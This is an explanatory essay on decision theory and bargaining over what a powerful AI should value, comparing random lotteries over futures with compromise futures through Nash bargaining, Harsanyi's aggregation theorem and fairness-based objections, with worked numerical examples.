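# Lotteries over futures versus compromise futures in bargaining over AI values

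## The choice between a lottery and a compromise

Bargaining over AI values is the problem of deciding what a very powerful AI system should aim at when the people it will affect want different things. The stakes are highest when the system can shape the long-run future, since its values could continue to affect events long after anyone can revise them. Each person or value system included in the bargain is a party. The parties may actually negotiate, or the system's designers may try to work out what the parties would agree to and build that in.

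Suppose party P values only bliss and party Q values only wisdom, so a future made wholly to either party's taste is worthless to the other. They could hold a lottery over futures, a random draw that decides which party's preferred future comes about as a whole. They could also agree on a compromise future, which is certain to give each of them part of what it wants. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives examples of two forms of compromise. In a divided future, parties with different values control different regions or resources. For example, people with common-sense ethical views might turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia while total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, took all the other galaxies within reach. In a blended future, the same resources serve several values at once, as they would if P and Q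 built a single society whose members were both very blissful and very wise.

Existing proposals for AI values lead to this choice. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a powerful AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and act on the wishes that people would then share. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems follow the agreements that people with different values would reach under idealised conditions, or approximations of those agreements that take fewer resources to work out.

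People's wishes may still conflict after they have been extrapolated and idealised. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, lists among the main problems with Yudkowsky's idea that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where people's wishes diverge, and to weigh how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so that a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor and muddled one of 60 per cent. Levine and colleagues suggest a more specific formula, which scores an agreement by multiplying the gains it brings to each party over a baseline without cooperation. The formula comes from bargaining theory, which normally lets the parties agree on a lottery.

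### Utilities and the Nash solution

Bargaining theorists give each future a utility for each party, which measures how good the future is by that party's standards. On P's scale, P's ideal future has a utility of 1 and Q's ideal has a utility of 0. To place a compromise on this scale, they find the gamble between the two ideals that P considers equally good. If P finds a certain compromise exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of P's ideal and a 30 per cent chance of Q's, the compromise has a utility of 0.7 for P. If P's preferences over gambles are consistent in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, P ranks every lottery by its average utility, so a fair coin flip between the two ideals has a utility of 0.5 for P.

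The zero point and unit of each party's utility scale are arbitrary. If P and Q both have a utility of 0.7, each is the same fraction of the way from the other party's ideal to its own, measured on its own scale, but this doesn't show that they are equally satisfied.

If we write P's utility first, P's ideal is the point (1, 0) and Q's ideal is (0, 1). Let the compromise be (k, k), with equal utilities to keep the arithmetic simple. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. We set it at (0, 0), which assumes that each party finds a breakdown exactly as bad as total victory for the other side. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities the parties could reach together, which so far means just these four points. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither party can gain unless the other loses. Both ideals and the compromise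 lie on it, since moving from any one of them to another makes one party worse off.

The size of k depends on how compatible the two ideals are and on how each party's utility grows with its share of the resources. One society might combine bliss and wisdom with little loss of either. Forethought contrasts this with Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters enormously but disagree over which deity to worship. No hybrid activity would satisfy both, so a blended future would give them a low k.

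Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for picking one point from the feasible set. The Nash solution is the feasible point with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(P's utility − P's disagreement utility) × (Q's utility − Q's disagreement utility).

With disagreement at (0, 0), the Nash product is one party's utility times the other's. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four conditions on a reasonable bargain from which Nash derived this product. The parties should not settle on a point if both could do better. If their positions are symmetrical, they should receive equal utility. Changing the units of either party's scale should not change the outcome. Nor should removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway. Critics most often attack this last condition, the "independence of irrelevant alternatives",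 and the rival Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces it with another. On the standard class of problems, the Nash solution is the only rule that meets all four.

### A good compromise and a poor one

If k is 0.7, the compromise is worth 0.7 to each party and a fair coin flip between their ideals is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer the compromise. The compromise also has the higher Nash product (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the coin flip), so allowing lotteries doesn't change the outcome.

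Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the same three options for a different purpose. Their parties are moral theories between which one person is undecided, and each theory's weight is that person's confidence in it. The weights enter the product as exponents on the gains, so a theory with more weight pulls the solution towards its own ideal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the compromise at (0.7, 0.7) beats every other option, including lotteries, when each theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. A good compromise can therefore remain the best option even when power is quite unequal. The formula selects a lottery only when the weights are more unequal than this. If P's weight is 0.8, for example, it selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of P's ideal.

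If k is instead 0.4, both parties prefer the coin, which is still worth 0.5 to each. If P and Q may not use lotteries, however, the Nash solution is the compromise. Its product is only 0.16, but each ideal leaves one party with nothing and so has a product of zero. The compromise would also be the Nash solution at k = 0.01, where it is nearly worthless to both parties. If they may toss a coin, the Nash solution is the coin, with a product of 0.25, and the compromise is no longer on the Pareto frontier because both parties can do better. At k = 0.4, a ban on lotteries would make each party worse off by a tenth of the distance between the other's ideal and its own.

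### How lotteries make the feasible set convex

A draw that gives P's ideal with chance p and Q's ideal otherwise is worth p to P and 1 − p to Q. With three chances in four for P, for example, the draw sits at (0.75, 0.25). As p runs from 0 to 1, the point moves along the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The same holds for any two feasible points (a, b) and (c, d). A draw with chance p of the first has the utilities

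(pa + (1 − p)c, pb + (1 − p)d),

and this point lies on the line between them, closer to whichever is more likely.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a feasible set that includes every lottery over its members is convex. Including the lotteries turns the four separate points of the running example into a solid shape. When k is 0.7, the shape has four corners, and the compromise is the outermost. When k is 0.4, the shape is a triangle whose corners are the disagreement point and the two ideals, and the compromise lies inside it.

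This reasoning requires that the parties can randomise and that each ranks lotteries by average utility, as Qin, Shi and Tan (2015) make plain in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*. Parties who can divide resources finely may get a convex set without randomising. Qin and colleagues add that randomising may be unrealistic in some applications. Economists have called it impractical in bargaining between employers and employees, for example.

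Theorists want convexity because without it the Nash solution may fail to single out one agreement. Suppose that P and Q can reach only two agreements, one worth (0.9, 0.3) and the other worth (0.3, 0.9). Both have a Nash product of 0.27, and choosing either would favour one party although nothing in the situation distinguishes them. If they can also agree to flip a fair coin between the two, the coin flip is worth 0.6 to each party, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. Its Nash product is 0.36, so the Nash solution selects it over either agreement.

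Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, proves the general version for two agreements worth (1, x) and (x, 1), with x between 0 and 1. Without lotteries, the agreements tie because the product of the parties' payoffs is x in both. With lotteries, the Nash solution is a fair coin flip between them, worth (1 + x)/2 to each party. Its product exceeds x by ((1 − x)/2)², so the coin flip's advantage grows as the two agreements become more one-sided. Peitler regards this as a defect in the Nash solution, because an arbitrator who ranks lotteries by their average would value the coin flip at the average of its two results and could never think it strictly better than both.

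Some economists prefer to do without lotteries. Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, show that no way of choosing among tied points preserves the properties that the Nash solution has on convex sets, and they construct a different rule. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, allow a solution to be a set of acceptable outcomes rather than just one. For P and Q, such a solution would include both lopsided agreements, and the parties would need some other way to choose between them.

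### Nash's reason for admitting lotteries

Nash's account of what people bargain about includes lotteries from the start. His basic notion is an "anticipation", a state of expectation that may include both certainties and probabilities. In his example, Mr. Smith may know that he will get a new Buick tomorrow, or that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. Each is an anticipation, and Mr. Smith can compare the two. Nash then assumes that any probability combination of available anticipations is also available, which makes the feasible set convex.

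Nash's bargaining theory covers only cases in which both individuals could gain. He notes that this still allows for cases where only one of them benefits in the end, because the "fair bargain" might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains, as in a lottery over futures.

One step of the proof requires convexity. Nash rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product is at (1, 1), then argues that no feasible point can have utilities adding up to more than 2. If one did, some point on the line between it and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. Convexity would make that point feasible, contradicting the choice of (1, 1) as the point with the largest product. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties. Within the square, the symmetry and efficiency conditions make (1, 1) the solution. By the condition on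 irrelevant alternatives, it remains the solution when the parts of the square that the parties cannot reach are removed. The pair of lopsided agreements shows how the step fails without lotteries. When (0.9, 0.3) is rescaled to (1, 1), the other agreement moves to (1/3, 3), where the utilities add up to about 3.3.

Even when the theory allows lotteries, the final bargain often doesn't include one. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The solution is a definite swap at a corner of the feasible set, much like the compromise at k = 0.7.

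Nash's justification is highly idealised. He assumes two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill and know each other's tastes fully, and he takes it for granted that they will carry out whatever the coin decides. He also treats two bargains as equivalent if each party gets the same utility from one as from the other, so for his purposes a graph of utilities captures everything essential about the situation.

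### Before the draw and after it

That last assumption obscures the difference between judging an arrangement before the draw (ex ante) and after it (ex post). An ex ante judgment is based on each party's prospects, and an ex post judgment on the world that results. With a fair coin, P and Q stand at (0.5, 0.5) before the toss and at (1, 0) or (0, 1) after it, whereas their positions under a sure compromise are the same at both times.

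Conley and Wilkie describe the contrast as one between fairness of opportunity and fairness of result. In their example, two identical free people toss a fair coin to decide which one will become the other's slave. Each may prefer this gamble to both staying free, and it divides the gains equally before the toss. After the toss, one of them is a slave, and Conley and Wilkie doubt that anybody could call the resulting society egalitarian or persuade the slave to accept the outcome as fair. They point out that bargainers end up with the outcomes of lotteries, and that a theorist must choose whether to test the prospects or the outcomes for fairness.

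Welfare economists have long disagreed about how a group should rank lotteries. John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group must rank them by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Peter Diamond objected that such a sum gives no weight to the fairness of giving each member a chance.

The difference between the coin and the compromise is easiest to see when k is exactly 0.5. Both are then worth 0.5 to each party and have a Nash product of 0.25, so Nash's theory gives no reason to choose one over the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, a donor torn between relieving poverty and improving animal welfare, for whom each cause's value rises in proportion to the money spent. The Nash approach rates splitting the budget and tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole of it as equally good, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money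 will generally be just as happy to toss the coin.

Such people may just like the split better, in which case its utility for them is above 0.5 and the example no longer compares two equally good options. Feelings about the procedure can also affect the utilities. Peitler observes that losing a public coin toss may be easier to bear than being passed over outright, and recommends imagining that the draw takes place in secret. So suppose that the utilities of P and Q include everything they care about, and that each is indifferent between the coin toss and the compromise. Is there still a moral difference between a coin toss worth (0.5, 0.5) and a certain future worth (0.5, 0.5)?

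## The case for allowing lotteries in the agreement

The case for lotteries is clearest when every available compromise is poor. At k = 0.4, P and Q both prefer the coin toss, so forbidding it makes each worse off by its own standards and benefits nobody else in the example. Similarly, a ban might require Annie and Bob, who worship rival deities, to each give up an even chance of a world devoted to their own deity for a hybrid that neither values.

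This argument rests on ex ante Pareto, the principle that if every party prefers one prospect to another, the preferred prospect is better. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, contrast it with ex post Pareto, which concerns what everyone prefers once the uncertainty is resolved. Ex post Pareto gives no reason to refuse the coin toss, because whether the toss ends in P's ideal or Q's, one party prefers the result to the compromise. An opponent of the toss therefore needs a further claim, such as that very unequal outcomes are bad in themselves, and must hold that this outweighs the parties' unanimous preference for the toss.

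On the ex ante view, there is also no moral difference between the coin and the sure compromise when they tie at k = 0.5. Suppose a group ranks the compromise even slightly above the coin there. Unless its ranking jumps suddenly, it will also rank a slightly worse compromise, say at k = 0.499, above the coin. But both parties prefer the coin to that compromise, so the group would be overriding their unanimous preference, which ex ante Pareto forbids. The same reasoning with a slightly better compromise shows that the group can't rank the coin above the compromise at k = 0.5.

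This argument depends on the parties including everyone whose interests count. If a lottery could harm people or animals whom nobody represents, the parties' unanimous agreement doesn't settle whether to allow it.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 shows how much follows from ex ante Pareto when the group itself has consistent preferences over gambles. It has three premises:

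- Each party ranks lotteries by its average utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by average utility, on a scale of its own.
- If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that never affects a choice. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) states the result in nearly this form, with "a Pareto condition" as the last premise.

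The third premise, that the group is indifferent whenever both parties are, follows from ex ante Pareto as long as both parties prefer some prospect to another. P and Q, for instance, both prefer the coin toss to a breakdown. Suppose both are indifferent between prospects X and Y, yet the group prefers Y. If we mix a tiny chance of the coin toss into X and an equal chance of a breakdown into Y, both parties prefer the first mixture, so the group must too, however tiny the chance. But if the group preferred Y to X by some definite amount, a small enough chance could not reverse that preference.

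The proof is short for P and Q. Let the group's utility be 0 for a breakdown, a for P's ideal and b for Q's ideal. We compare the compromise at k = 0.4 with a lottery that gives each ideal a 40 per cent chance and a breakdown a 20 per cent chance. Both options are worth 0.4 to each party, so the parties are indifferent between them, and the group must be too. Since the group ranks lotteries by their averages, it values the lottery at 0.4a + 0.4b. It must value the compromise the same, which is a times P's utility plus b times Q's. A better compromise, such as k = 0.7, needs one more step because its utilities add up to more than any lottery between the ideals can provide. We first mix the compromise with a chance of a breakdown and then find the matching lottery.

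Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this the foundational result of a field that seeks rational and democratic collective decisions. The theorem implies that if an AI has consistent preferences over gambles but maximises anything other than a weighted sum, it will rank some pair of prospects against the wishes of every party, provided it can face the full range of lotteries. Suppose the designers give P and Q equal weights of 1 and add a bonus of 0.3 for any outcome that treats the two equally. The compromise at k = 0.4 then scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1. The coin scores only 1, because each of its results is unequal and earns no bonus. The AI therefore chooses the compromise, although both parties prefer the coin.

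Harsanyi believed the theorem provided a foundation for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and others rejected this, for reasons that Mongin and Pivato trace to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences over gambles and needn't measure how well off anyone is. The dispute matters less for a bargain between value systems, because nobody has to claim that the weighted sum measures the total good in the world.

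More seriously for bargainers, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the fair coin to other draws. With equal weights, the group's utility is 1 for the coin toss and 0.8 for the compromise at k = 0.4, so the group ranks the coin higher, as both parties do. But its utility is also 1 for P's ideal, Q's ideal and every other draw between them, so giving P everything without a draw is just as good as the toss. No choice of weights makes the toss better than both ideals, because its utility is the average of theirs. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi begins from this point. Supporters of lotteries in bargaining need another source for the odds, and the Nash solution provides them.

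### How bargaining weights set the odds

Suppose P and Q have no compromise at all and must choose between their two ideals. Let P's bargaining weight be p and Q's be 1 − p, and let λ be the chance that the draw gives P its ideal. With the disagreement point at each party's worst, P gains λ and Q gains 1 − λ. The weighted Nash product is

λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p).

The product is largest where its logarithm is largest, and the slope of the logarithm is

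p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ).

This is positive when λ is below p, zero when λ equals p, and negative when λ is above p. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery in which each party's chance of winning equals its bargaining weight. A party with 70 per cent of the weight gets a 70 per cent chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state this result as Proposition 1 and call the solution the "random dictator" point.

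Without a lottery, the weights would not affect the choice between the two ideals, since both have a Nash product of zero even if P has 90 per cent of the weight. A lottery lets a small difference in power make a small difference to the agreement.

The odds also depend on what happens if talks fail. Suppose the weights are still equal, but a breakdown is worth 0.2 to P instead of 0, perhaps because P would keep some territory. P's gain from the draw is now λ − 0.2, and the product (λ − 0.2)(1 − λ) is largest at λ = 0.6. P gets the better odds because it would lose less from a breakdown.

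The disagreement point can eliminate the draw entirely. Suppose a breakdown means war, and P considers war as far below Q's ideal as Q's ideal is below P's own. P's disagreement utility is then −1, while Q's stays at 0. The product becomes (λ + 1)(1 − λ), or 1 − λ², which is largest at λ = 0, so Q gets its ideal for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the general rule: extend the line between the two ideals until it covers everything that both parties would accept over a breakdown, find the random dictator point on the longer line, and take the available point closest to it. Allowing lotteries therefore does not guarantee every party a chance of getting its ideal. Whether a party gets one depends on the disagreement point, which an AI's designers may have to choose themselves if the bargain is imaginary.

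Proposition 1 covers a choice between two options, but parties who disagree about several things usually have more than two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally confident in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1m on reducing the risk of human extinction or on supporting homeless people. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, and much more strongly favours spending the money on reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless, and much more strongly favours not killing.

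If Jenny settles the two questions separately, then under Proposition 1 she should toss a fair coin for each. On the scale that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, each theory assigns 10 to its favourite combination and −10 to the other theory's favourite, so the two coin tosses are worth 0 to each theory on average. If she treats the questions as one decision, the Nash solution is to let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count it as a defect that the answer depends on how Jenny divides up her decisions, since nobody can work out every decision at once. For the ex ante view, the example is mainly a reason to look for trades before tossing coins. The trade is better than the coins by ex ante Pareto because it is worth more to both theories, just as the coin is better than a poor compromise.

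### Building a machine to carry out the bargain

Harsanyi's theorem suggests an obvious way to carry out an agreement: build one AI that maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. This works well when the frontier has a corner. At k = 0.7, with both weights set to 1, the compromise scores 1.4 and each party's ideal scores 1, so the AI brings about the compromise without a lottery.

The method fails when the frontier is the straight line between the two ideals. If P's weight is w and Q's is 1 − w, a draw with chance λ for P scores wλ + (1 − w)(1 − λ). The machine maximizes this score by giving P everything (λ = 1) when w is above one half and giving Q everything (λ = 0) when w is below it. When w is one half, every value of λ has the same score. A fair coin toss then scores no better than giving P everything, so the parties can't rely on the machine to deliver (0.5, 0.5).

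In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a mailing list message, Dai (2008) illustrates the problem with two AIs. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips, the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its preferred item, and 0 otherwise, so an even division is worthless to both. They consider handing their assets to a new AI that maximises a combination of their utilities. The new AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was slight. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge, because it should accept only if the merger gives it a chance of close to one half. Dai concludes that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory, and that the standard notion of rationality may be too narrow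 for agents that act on behalf of groups.

Uncertainty about which ideal will be easier to bring about can sometimes replace the coin flip. Suppose the easier ideal will be worth 1.1 to its party instead of 1, and each party thinks its own ideal is equally likely to be the easier one. A machine that gives the parties equal weight will choose the easier ideal, so each party's expected value is half of 1.1, or 0.55, which is better than a fair coin would give it. But this depends on both parties sharing the same uncertainty. If everyone already knows that staples are easier, the paperclip AI has no chance of getting its ideal.

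The parties can instead toss the coin before they build anything. If it lands heads, they build a machine that maximises P's utility, and if tails, one that maximises Q's. Either machine has consistent preferences, and each party has the prospect of 0.5 it bargained for.

In the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan (2013) gives a general result that seems to favour weighted sums. A policy here is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. Since choosing between two policies at random is also a policy, the feasible set is convex. For any point on the frontier of a convex set, there is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two parties) that touches the set there without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the weights of a sum that is largest at that point, so every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. If the frontier is straight, however,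 the line touches all of it, so the sum that is largest at the fair coin is equally large at every other point on the frontier.

Commenters on the post, including Wei Dai, objected that the weights come too late to be useful, because somebody must first decide which point on the frontier all sides can accept and then work backwards to the weights, or toss a coin to choose between sets of weights. One commenter asked why anybody would compute the Nash solution, derive the weights from it and build a machine to find the same solution again, when they could give the machine each party's utilities and have it apply the Nash solution directly. Nisan accepted that the theorem doesn't help anyone find the weights, but replied that a party who could commit to a policy for all future situations would have only one choice to make, and so would need only one set of weights.

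The objection shows that if P and Q toss the coin first, their agreement exists only in the toss, and the machine they build afterwards contains none of the loser's values. That doesn't make tossing first a bad deal for them, because each still gets the prospect it agreed to.

A machine that applied the Nash solution itself would take both parties into account, but it would violate Independence, the axiom that mixing the same third prospect into two options doesn't change which is better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with a case in which P's ideal and Q's ideal tie. Mixing each half and half with P's ideal gives P's ideal for certain in the first case and a fair coin toss between the two ideals in the second. Independence requires these mixtures to tie too, but the Nash product is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't regard the violation as an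 objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximising a weighted average must break some axiom of expected utility theory. But it does create a practical difficulty. If the machine recalculated the product after the toss, it would get zero and choose to toss again, so its designers would have to bind it to the first result.

### Bargaining rules that do without lotteries

The case for allowing lotteries has to rest on ex ante Pareto and on what the parties prefer. Supporters can't just argue that bargaining theory requires a convex set, because someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with the future can consistently adopt Conley and Wilkie's rule, or Nakada and Nakamura's, neither of which requires one.

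Giving up lotteries also creates a problem for anyone who wants to build a weighted-sum machine. At k = 0.4, the compromise is on the frontier if P and Q can choose only between it and the two ideals. But if the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 0.4, while the ideal of the party with the larger weight scores at least 0.5, so no weighted sum selects the compromise. Designers who reject the coin in favor of the compromise at k = 0.4 must therefore also reject the kind of machine that Harsanyi's theorem supports.

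### Parties who disagree about the odds or dislike gambling

Ex ante Pareto is most convincing when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose P and Q decide to settle the matter with a race, and each is 80 per cent confident of winning. Each values the race at 0.8 and a good compromise at 0.7, so both prefer the race. But their chances of winning can't add up to 160 per cent, so at least one is overconfident. Their agreement is therefore a much weaker reason to hold the race than it would be to flip a coin that both know to be fair.

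Economists call it risk when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and uncertainty when people must form their own, as in a bet on a horse race. Mongin and Pivato explain that a group can respect both the ex ante and ex post criteria under risk but not under uncertainty, and that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend to uncertainty for essentially the same reason. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out that the theorem assumes all individuals face the same lotteries.

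A public coin meets this condition, but the futures being decided between may not. P and Q could agree that the coin is fair and still disagree about how likely an AI aimed at bliss is to produce any. Dai gives an example of how such disagreement can prevent a merger. Two AIs that want the same thing find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 units of utility. A try costs $1, which would be worth 2 units if spent elsewhere. Acting separately, each AI tries its own guess and expects 2.7. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it gives each guess a 45 per cent chance. It then expects only 1.35 from a try, less than the dollar is worth elsewhere, so it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

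The argument also assumes that each party ranks gambles by average utility, and some value systems don't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention moral theories that follow a maximin rule, which judges a gamble by its worst possible result, and say they don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to include them. If Q follows this rule, it considers a coin toss as bad as certain defeat, because defeat is the worst that can happen. The same is true of a lottery that gives Q a 99% chance of its own ideal. Q would prefer almost any compromise to either gamble, so P and Q no longer both prefer the coin toss, and ex ante Pareto doesn't apply. Q's utility for the compromise is also undefined, because no gamble between the two ideals is exactly as good as the compromise.

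A similar problem arises when parties hold several probability estimates at once without settling on one. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (2007) proves that no rule of Harsanyi's kind can combine such parties' preferences, even if they all hold the same set of estimates.

A milder dislike of gambling can also reverse the result. Suppose P and Q both value a chance p of getting their ideal at p², so that a fair coin is worth only 0.25 to each. As the odds change, the values of the lotteries now trace a curve below the straight line between the two ideals, so allowing lotteries no longer makes the feasible set convex. If each party values a compromise at 0.4, each finds it as good as a 63 per cent chance of its ideal. Both therefore prefer the compromise to the coin, and ex ante Pareto favours it.

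## The case that a fair chance has value of its own

A weighted sum with equal weights rates a fair coin toss between the two ideals no higher than giving P its ideal outright. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that this is a mistake. His example has two equally likely states of the world, such as a coin landing heads or tails. An outright award gives P its ideal in both states, while a toss gives each party its ideal in one state. P's utility comes first in each pair.

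| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Award to P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The utilities add up to 1 in every cell, but Diamond preferred the toss because it gives both parties a "fair shake". In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) present the case as a government with one indivisible good to give to one of two identical citizens. In the lecture slides *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal asks whether a parent with one free ticket to Hawaii should flip a coin between two children who both want it. Many people would say yes, even though the parent loves both children and giving the ticket to either one would do as much good.

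P prefers the award and Q prefers the toss, so ex ante Pareto doesn't favor either act. Diamond could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions about the parties and about respecting their shared preferences. He rejected the premise that the group should rank lotteries by average utility, as each party does.

### Why Diamond's preference breaks Independence

Diamond's preference breaks Independence in the same way the Nash product does. The award is an even mixture of (1, 0) with itself, and the toss is an even mixture of (1, 0) with (0, 1). A group that gives P and Q equal weight considers (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, so Independence requires it to rank the award and the toss equally.

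The objection to the toss holds even without the assumption of equal weight. If the group thought P's ideal even slightly better than Q's, Independence would require it to prefer the award to P over the toss.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes, defends the premise that Diamond rejected, arguing that the axioms behind average utility are widely agreed to be necessary for any rational agent. Diamond's objection was that an axiom may suit a person's own decisions and still be wrong for a group. Someone who likes two holidays equally has no reason to toss a coin, because nobody loses out if they just pick one, but when a group just picks P, Q loses without having had a chance.

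### A welfare function that favours the toss

Epstein and Segal show how a group can prefer the toss and still rank all lotteries in an orderly way. They keep Harsanyi's assumption that individuals rank lotteries by average utility, along with a strong form of ex ante Pareto. They replace Independence with two axioms that apply when the group is indifferent between two prospects. Under mixture symmetry, the group doesn't care which prospect gets the better odds, so a two-thirds chance of P's ideal is as good as a two-thirds chance of Q's. Caring about this would contradict the judgment that the two sides' claims balance. Under randomisation preference, if one person prefers the first prospect and another prefers the second, the group strictly prefers an even chance of each to either prospect alone.

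With a technical assumption of continuity, these axioms hold exactly when the group's welfare function is quadratic, meaning that it contains squares and products of the individuals' utilities, and has the right shape to reward even mixtures. For P and Q, a simple member of this family is

W = λ(p² + q²) + 2pq,

where p and q are the two parties' average utilities before the draw and λ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The following scores use λ = 0.5.

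| Option | Average utilities | Sum | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award to P | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toss with a two-thirds chance for P | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 | 0.72 |
| Fair toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Compromise at k = 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Compromise at k = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Compromise at k = 0.7 | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.47 |

The fair toss now scores higher than both the award and any toss with uneven odds. This advantage depends on averaging each party's utility before applying the formula. If the group scored the two possible results separately and then averaged the scores, each result would score 0.5 and the toss would score no higher than the award.

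Epstein and Segal show that W rises with the average of the parties' utilities and falls with their spread. As λ approaches 1, the spread stops mattering and the group ranks options by the sum of the utilities. At λ = 0, the formula is twice the product of the utilities, so the Nash product with the disagreement point at zero belongs to the same family, provided both utilities stay above zero.

Unlike the Nash product, the other members of the family give rankings that depend on the units of each party's scale. Epstein and Segal's interpretation of W requires that one individual can meaningfully be called twice as well off as another. The utilities of P and Q don't support such comparisons, because their zero points and units are arbitrary. Anyone who used W to choose an AI's values would first have to decide how much a unit of P's satisfaction counts against a unit of Q's.

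### Counting the chance as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome argues that a group can prefer the toss without giving up Independence. If fairness matters, a full description of the outcome should mention it. "Q loses after a fair toss" and "Q loses without having had a chance" are then different outcomes, and the group may value them differently.

Suppose the group subtracts 0.2 whenever a party loses without having had a chance to win. The award then scores 0.8 in both states and the toss scores 1 in both, so the toss has the higher average. Independence no longer implies a tie, because the award and the toss no longer lead to the same outcome when the coin lands heads.

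Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this reply but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether doing so leads to contradiction. Harsanyi's theorem, for instance, requires the group to rank every lottery over outcomes, including one that gives "P wins after a fair toss" for certain. That lottery is impossible, since a toss that P is certain to win isn't fair. Redescription could also make Independence empty, because if any difference in how an outcome came about can make it a new outcome, no preference will ever violate the axiom. Defenders of this approach therefore need to explain why fairness deserves a separate description when other differences don't.

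If the group subtracts 0.2 because Q minds being passed over, the loss belongs in Q's utility, and the group can go on adding up utilities as before. If neither party minds and the group subtracts 0.2 anyway, the group is giving weight to something besides how good the future is for P and for Q.

### Whether a chance is good for the person who has it

Bradley and Stefánsson ask what must be true of individuals for the toss to be better. They assume ex ante Pareto and compare the individuals' dislike of risk with the group's dislike of inequality. If all the individuals have the same attitude to risk, the toss is better than the award exactly when the group dislikes inequality more than the individuals dislike risk.

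In their example, $100 can go to Ann or to Bob. If both are neutral about risk, a fair coin toss for the money is as good for each of them as a sure $50. Suppose the group dislikes inequality, and considers giving one person $100 and the other nothing only as good as giving each $40. The toss is then better than giving the money directly to one of them, because it is as good for each person as $50. If Ann and Bob disliked risk so much that the toss was worth only $30 to each, giving the money directly to one of them would be better.

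This is a problem for a popular alternative to ranking gambles by average utility, on which people give extra weight to the worse results. Bradley and Stefánsson consider two patients who need the same kidney and who each value a chance p of getting it at p² times its full value. An even chance is then worth a quarter of a kidney to each patient, so a coin toss is worth half a kidney in total, while giving the kidney to one of them outright is worth a whole one. A group that wants to do the most good will therefore avoid the toss, and only a strong dislike of inequality could change the ranking.

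Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory on which chances are themselves goods, and going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and an even chance of getting it is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each. Tossing a coin for it is then worth 1.2 in total, while giving it to one patient outright is worth 1, so even a group that cares only about the sum would prefer the toss.

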